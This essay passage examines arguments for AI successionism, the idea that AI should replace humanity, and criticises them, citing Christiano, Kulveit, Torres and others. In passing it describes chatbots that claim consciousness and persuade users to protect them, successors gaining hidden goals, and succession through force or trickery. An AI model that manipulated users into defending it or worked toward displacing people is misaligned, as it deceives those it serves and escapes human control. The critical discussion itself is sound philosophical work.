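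In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness requires self-maintenance, but he describes a simple AI system that would maintain itself in a minimal way. If he is right, engineers could fairly easily meet Faggella's second criterion, self-maintenance, without learning anything about the first, consciousness.

Someone unsure whether the successors would be conscious could still favor replacement. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of conscious successors is worth 1,000, and a future of unconscious successors is worth 0. If there is a 10% chance that the successors would be conscious, replacement has an expected value of 100, compared with 1 for keeping humans.

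But that person would do better to wait. Suppose research could settle the question in a thousand years, and the successors' future would last a billion. Waiting would lose a millionth of that future, or 0.0001 in expected value, but gain 0.9, because there is a 90% chance that replacement would have given up a human future for nothing. The calculation assumes that research can answer the question and that people can wait that long. It also leaves out the possibility that successors would be conscious and miserable, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

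### A purpose for the species

Sutton has also claimed that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. The essay *The Silicon Man*, in the magazine Arena, develops this idea at length. It begins with Elon Musk's remark that humanity increasingly looks like a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. The essayist suggests that playing this role for superintelligence might be the meaning of human life.

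On this view, a thing can have a purpose without a designer, as a finch's beak is for cracking nuts. Digital minds could copy and edit themselves easily, but they could never have arisen unaided, because no natural process arranges atoms into a computer chip. Carbon chemistry can start evolution on its own, and evolution can produce animals clever enough to make chips. Humans therefore had to come before digital minds, and building superintelligence will be their largest effect on the universe.

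The essayist accepts that having a function is not enough to give human lives meaning. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people learning that aliens had bred them for food, which would explain why they existed without giving their lives meaning. A satisfying purpose must also be cosmic in scale, connect with ordinary lives and be good. Superintelligence would connect with ordinary lives because models learn from human writing, including Reddit posts. The essayist calls the third condition the most tenuous, and defends it by arguing that there is no reason to assume digital minds would have worse moral judgement than human ones.

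The comparison with the beak fails whether or not these conditions hold. Beaks have their shape because finches that cracked nuts well left more offspring. No human ancestor survived because its descendants would one day build computers, since natural selection can't favor a trait for benefits that don't yet exist. Even an enormous effect need not be a purpose, as with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and made room for mammals.

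Even if humans have a biological function, they aren't obliged to fulfil it. Otherwise, using contraception would be wrong. If a superintelligence discovered the meaning of life, it could tell people about it, so the discovery would hardly be a reason for them to disappear.

### The charge of speciesism

Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. The word comes from animal ethics, where it describes someone who discounts a being's interests merely because of its species. The strongest version of the charge is that discounting a being's interests because it is made of silicon is no more justified than discounting them because of sex or skin colour, as people once did.

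In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that a definition of moral value that required a human body would be hard to justify. She objects to replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as people prefer their own families. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

This answer is honest, but racists also say that they prefer their own kind, so partiality needs a limit. A mother may feed her own children first, but she may not enslave the neighbours' children. Likewise, partiality can justify refusing to be replaced without justifying mistreating AI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. That could be true even if he is wrong to welcome succession.

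Another reply does not depend on partiality toward humans. People who oppose speciesism object to cleverer beings disregarding the interests of less clever ones. In another line that Kulveit quotes, Faggella describes successors as "the kind that is above man as man is above rodents". If this superiority entitled AI to replace people, it would also entitle people to do as they liked with rodents, which is the attitude that opponents of speciesism condemn. Campaigns for equality have also asked those who already had rights to share them, without asking them to die out.

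More than 8 billion people are alive now, and a violent replacement would end their lives and plans. Successionists could answer that replacement might happen gently, with people having fewer children until there were none, as in Tegmark's "Descendants". If everyone freely chose this, most of the moral objection would disappear. But Kulveit points out that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery.

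### Which unaligned successors might be good

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes the successionists' question seriously but does not accept their answer. He distinguishes two ways a universe full of AI could be good. The AI systems might share human preferences, or they might flourish on their own terms, in ways that people would be glad of. He spent most of his time on the first and considered the second a plausible plan B.

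Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction. He is thinking mainly about what it would do with the other stars and galaxies, not about what would happen to people on Earth. He tentatively guesses that AI flourishing on its own terms might recover 25% of the value lost by building unaligned AI, though he thinks further work could move that estimate to zero or above 90%.

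He rejects the idea that people should be happy for their AI descendants no matter what those descendants do. People who hold this view tend to compare AI to children, but he thinks comparing it to companies would be just as accurate. A machine version of PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing a strange goal that evolved from profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything.

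Joe Carlsmith uses Faggella's phrase "worthy successor" for an idea further from replacement. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, he described a civilisation guided toward greater wisdom, with AI as a set of tools that might help people think more clearly.

Kulveit accuses successionists of exploiting this ambiguity by defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then acting as if they had shown that the kind likely to happen by default would be good. Christiano's essay supports only the modest claim. It also gives people a reason to wait, since nobody yet knows which unaligned systems would be good successors.

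### Successors who used to be human

Olle Häggström has criticised people who welcome the end of humanity. In 2023 he helped write a letter asking future AI systems to spare humans. *Epistle to the successor* updates that letter and appeals to what an advanced AI might see as its own interests. Its writer hopes the letter will enter training data, but admits that the attempt is probably quixotic. It does at least address an AI that doesn't already care about people and so would give no weight to an appeal to human interests.

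In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects to the label that Häggström and Samuel use. Torres argues that it draws attention to people who want separate AI systems to displace humanity, and away from a larger group who want to become the successors themselves. This larger group hopes aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds. In Torres's view, both groups want a new kind of being to replace biological humans, but they disagree about whose descendants those beings should be.

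Torres divides the programme into two steps: creating or becoming a posthuman species, then letting it replace humanity. A person could support the first and oppose the second. Torres thinks this position is implausible because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would want the resources that keep them alive.

The point about the label is a good one. A biologist at the symposium expected only a select group of people to make it through a merger with AI. But not all of Torres's examples show a wish for replacement. Dario Amodei wrote that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations and that they carry risks, which is far from wanting biological humans to disappear. Coexistence would also depend on what posthumans value and what could make them keep an agreement. Human societies support people who produce nothing, but they have never done so across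 such a large gap in power.

### Why the belief spreads

Kulveit asks why people might adopt successionism, not whether it is true. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that humans might not stay in control of much more powerful minds, but they want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, want to be on the winning side and remember that technology has usually made life better.

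Successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity, relieves all of these tensions at once. In this story, the people building AI are heroes, history is on their side, and the future will be good. The story draws on familiar ideas, such as the cruelty of humans, the widening of moral concern to excluded groups, and Moravec's picture of machines as "mind children". Kulveit thinks people relieve the tensions this way less often than by telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

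AI systems may spread the belief too. A chatbot that claims to be conscious and forms a bond with its user can persuade the user to protect it and argue for its rights. Companies create an opposing pressure by training their models to seem harmless and content. Kulveit doesn't know which pressure will be stronger, but he warns against mistaking an AI's skill at persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

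None of this shows that successionism is false, since a comforting belief can be true. One could also apply the same method to Kulveit's own side, because people who dread becoming obsolete have a motive to find fault with successionists. Kulveit does think successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately.

If AI developers would be drawn to the idea whether or not it was true, as the account suggests, its popularity among them is weak evidence for it. Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among people close to AI development, and to grow as more powerful systems approach. Researchers could test this by comparing AI developers with equally well-informed scientists in other fields. So far the evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as the guest list in New York.

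### Whether a worthy successor would stay worthy

Even if people found a successor that met every criterion and stepped aside, it could then edit the values they had chosen it for. A successor that refused to do so would keep its makers' moral mistakes, and could hardly become the moral superior that successionists hope for. But if it was willing to change them, people's judgement that it was worthy would apply only to its first version.

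Faggella might answer that people should judge how a successor changes its mind, as parents try to teach children to think well rather than dictate their conclusions. That is the right thing to judge, but the standard would have to be extremely high. If a successor redesigned itself once a week, and each redesign had a 99.9% chance of preserving what made it worthy, the chance that it was still worthy would be about 37% after 19 years and under 1% after 96 years.

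Sutton himself told Patel that what its own copies learn could corrupt a digital mind. The mind might send copies away to study different subjects, then read what they had learned back into itself. That knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals, and the mind could stop being the same one after absorbing them. He expects this to become a major security problem. The risk also counts against his optimism, because the mind that people were proud to have created might not last.

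Copying would also bring Faggella's two criteria into conflict. The copies that multiplied best would spread, and Bostrom's argument suggests that they might not be conscious. The population could keep gaining potentia long after it had no conscious members left.

A change of hardware might have the same result in a single step. If Seth is right that consciousness depends on being alive, a successor with a living, brain-like body could lose consciousness by moving to an ordinary chip that ran the same program. It would still describe its happiness exactly as before, and no humans would be left to question those reports.
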